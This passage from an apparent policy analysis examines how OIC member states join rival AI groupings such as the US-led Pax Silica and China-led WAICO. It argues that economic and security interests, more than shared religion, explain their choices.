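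No passage in the Compact is known to be traceable to a proposal from the OIC, a Gulf state or Indonesia.

### Who has joined which grouping

Outside the UN, Muslim-majority states have joined competing AI groupings. The two most important in 2026 are Pax Silica, led by the United States, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), led by China.

Pax Silica is meant to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. It began in December 2025 with seven countries and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January, and Kazakhstan in June. Another text, the AI Opportunity statement, has 35 signatories, which some news reports have mistaken for the number of Pax Silica members. Bahrain signed the statement without joining Pax Silica, according to Middle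 East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

The National (2026) reported in January that Saudi Arabia's talks on joining the Pax Silica consortium were in the "early stages". Five months later, the newspaper's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not list Saudi Arabia as a member.

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members, of which 16 belong to the OIC, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman, Algeria and Senegal. Iran, Brunei, Sudan and Togo signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

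| Grouping | Size | OIC members in it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 in August 2026 | At least Kazakhstan, Qatar and the UAE | Supply chains and investment |
| WAICO | 37 in August 2026 | 16 | Training, technology and a larger role for developing countries |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | 16 in mid-2025 | 12, including Saudi Arabia, which hosts it | Growth of the digital economy |
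| Hiroshima Process Friends Group | 49 countries at its launch in 2024 | Several, including Turkey and the UAE | Support for the G7's guidance to AI developers |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | 11 Southeast Asian states | Brunei, Indonesia and Malaysia | Shared work on AI safety |

Turkey and the UAE endorsed the Hiroshima process's code of conduct for advanced AI developers but did not influence its text. The G7, which has no Muslim-majority member, finished the code in October 2023, and the two countries joined the supporting Friends Group in May 2024.

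Malaysia's role in the ASEAN AI Safety Network is closer to real influence. Malaysia promoted the network while it chaired ASEAN, and the other leaders agreed to it. Malaysia succeeded because it held the chair and had a practical proposal. Religion can't explain why Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines accepted the network. The network would matter more if those countries shared test results or changed how they approve AI systems.

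The Digital Cooperation Organization, founded in 2020, gives Saudi Arabia a similar permanent role. In mid-2025, three-quarters of its members were OIC states. Greece, Cyprus, Ghana and Rwanda were also members, but Indonesia, Iran, Turkey and the UAE were not. In 2025 the organization launched a self-assessment tool that helps developers and users find human rights risks in AI systems. The tool will have had influence if ministries or companies change a system because of it, but no such case has turned up.

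### Why one religious bloc is in rival groupings

Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) do not have to follow a common foreign policy, and each state joins whichever grouping offers what it lacks.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said the country wants to process its minerals and make high-tech goods instead of exporting raw materials (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*, 2026). American and allied investors could help with that. President Tokayev then went to Shanghai and praised WAICO as a potential leader in global AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, so choosing only the American side would harm its interests.

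Indonesia's reasons for joining WAICO were economic too. President Prabowo Subianto ordered the signing at a cabinet meeting on 13 July. ANTARA reported that Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed, linked it to the UN's development goals. He said the next day that the benefit was "to ensure Indonesia does not fall behind in AI development" (ANTARA, 2026).

China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union and the BRICS countries among the groups China wants to support. The OIC is not listed, although most of its members would qualify through at least one of the other groups.

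Security divides OIC states even more sharply. The same publication links the US easing of chip controls for the UAE in July to Emirati support for the US in its conflict with Iran. Iran signed the WAICO agreement later that month. Shared religion was unlikely to bring the Emirati and Iranian governments into the same AI alliance.

Religious solidarity did not keep Qatar out of Pax Silica. *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (The New Arab, 2026) notes that Israel was one of the seven founding members. Qatar has no diplomatic relations with Israel and signed the declaration four months after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Doha in September 2025.

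The groupings also disagree about the UN's Global Digital Compact. WAICO's members plan to help carry it out. Brussels Report (2026) wrote that Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, wants that grouping to shape an alternative and thinks the Compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" will make countries duplicate each other's investments. Kazakhstan has joined both groupings and can take part in both as long as neither asks it to do something the other forbids, such as adopting one side's technical standards exclusively.

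### What Gulf money has bought

The Gulf states have money, energy and land for data centres, and a government that controls scarce computing power can set terms for its use. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, considers the Gulf states well placed to play a major role in developing AI, and finds their ambitions most visible in large projects by state-backed companies.

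*Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, describes the country's membership in Pax Silica as part of a $1.4 trillion economic and technology framework with the United States. It mentions Emirati investments in Anthropic and xAI, and the first 500 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus, due in 2026. It gives trust, trade and technology as reasons for the partnership, but no religious ones.

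It is hard to show that this money has changed Pax Silica's texts. Middle East AI News credits the UAE with helping to shape the rules, but the founding countries launched the declaration a month before the UAE joined. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, as published by the Government of Lithuania, opens with prosperity, supply chains and economic security. The UAE could have contributed to the later *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which supports "pro-growth" regulation, joint exports and private investment. The joint statement contains no duty to test models for loss of control and nothing specific to Islam.

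The UAE's best claim to influence is a technical proposal from the Emirati company G42. In February 2026, G42 offered a system that continuously shows American partners where their chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system uses cryptographic tracking instead of the periodic audits that most compliance schemes rely on, and G42 presented it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. If Kazakhstan or India adopted it, G42 would have changed how other states account for AI hardware.

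No other member is known to have adopted the proposal. It gives the US government what it was already asking for, so it is also evidence of American influence on the UAE. Emirati influence would be clearer if the UAE used its data centres to get something its partners had not wanted, such as independent safety tests.

### What OIC ministers have agreed

The OIC-15 Dialogue Platform brings together 15 of the OIC's more technologically advanced members and is led by the organisation's science committee, COMSTECH, according to Pakistan Observer. At a meeting in Tehran from 18 to 20 May 2025, the platform's ministers and senior officials adopted a declaration on cooperation in AI, under the theme of trustworthy and ethical AI for sustainable development, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Advancing AI for Sustainable Development in Muslim World* (2025).

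The theme was general enough for almost any UN meeting, but at the same gathering Iran's vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, proposed a high-level OIC steering committee for AI development, according to Iran Daily's *Iran urges expansion of AI cooperation among Muslim nations*. A committee with a budget could have pooled data for Muslim languages or bought computing time for poorer members. No record that the OIC created the committee has turned up, nor has any report on how members carried out the declaration. Fourteen months later Iran joined WAICO, which already had a treaty, a headquarters and a council with power to make decisions.

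Saudi Arabia also used its role as host of the UN's internet governance forum in December 2024 to announce its own Riyadh Declaration on AI. It did so at the start of the forum, before delegates could have negotiated the text. The minister who presented it spoke of unequal access to algorithms, data and computing power, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration* (2024). Poorer countries generally share these concerns. The announcement gave Saudi Arabia publicity but did not bind anyone else.

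Islamic institutions read one another's work. For example, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy reviewed the Riyadh Charter before ruling on AI, though the ruling does not show which of the charter's ideas, if any, the jurists used.

### The Rome Call and moral authority

Religious leaders may be able to persuade people who distrust governments and technology companies. The best-known attempt to use this influence on AI is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government were among the first signatories. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

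Bin Bayyah, of the UAE Council for Fatwa, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in January 2023, alongside a representative of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. His organisation, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, later helped organise a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024, where 16 more signatories joined, including leaders from Asian religions. This was influence in the narrow sense that a Muslim institution helped persuade others to endorse a text.

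Evidence that the Call changed what its signatories did is much harder to find. Microsoft and IBM had published their own AI principles before the Call, and the Call has no inspectors or penalties. The UAE abstained on the UN's autonomous weapons resolution months after its leading jurist signed the Call, and no Emirati AI law is known to cite it.

Moral influence may be slow and leave no public record, for example when an engineer refuses a project because of something a religious leader said. That is equally possible for almost any declaration, so a product decision that a company reversed after reviewing the six principles would be better evidence.

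The Vatican has been more successful than Muslim jurists at turning its interest in AI into a seat on a UN advisory body. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised the Vatican on AI, was a member of the body whose fund proposal appears in the Compact, but no Islamic jurist was. The UN can more easily identify whom to invite from the Catholic Church because the Church has a single leader and its own diplomats, while Muslims have no equivalent.

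### Developing countries, investors or a religious bloc?

Most of the evidence suggests that these states act as developing countries or investors. Their officials give economic reasons for joining groupings and often appeal to global inequality. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Prabowo made an argument that a Brazilian or Kenyan president could also have made: developing countries must not be mere consumers of technology, and innovation must not become a wall between rich and poor nations (Prayoga, 2026, *Prabowo Minta Negara Berkembang Tak Cuma jadi Konsumen AI, Dorong Akses Ristek*).

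This explanation also predicts the splits. The richest Gulf states need American chips and can pay for them, so the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica. Countries that need training and cheap models had more reason to join WAICO. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that analysts regard WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. Oman is an exception among the Gulf monarchies, perhaps because it has long tried to keep good relations with all sides.

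A shared religious vocabulary may help states agree when they would otherwise be unlikely to. All 53 ICESCO members approved the Riyadh Charter, including governments that are rivals or enemies, and Iran was able to host ministers from other OIC states to discuss AI. Indonesian and Saudi officials can use terms such as trusteeship to discuss ethics without appearing to accept either an American or a Chinese framework. This can make a first meeting easier, but the resulting texts are general, and members have not used them as a common position in the UN, Pax Silica or WAICO.

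Religion has helped OIC states coordinate mainly on religious subjects, such as Islamophobia. Some AI issues also concern religion. The Jeddah Declaration raised the treatment of Muslim minorities by biased systems, and the OIC could ask the UN scientific panel to assess whether AI models describe Muslims as violent more often than other people. Rich and poor members would have few economic reasons to disagree about this request, and it would probably attract votes from outside the OIC. A common position on export controls or limits on frontier models is much harder to reach, since the UAE, Iran and Indonesia would each gain or lose something different.
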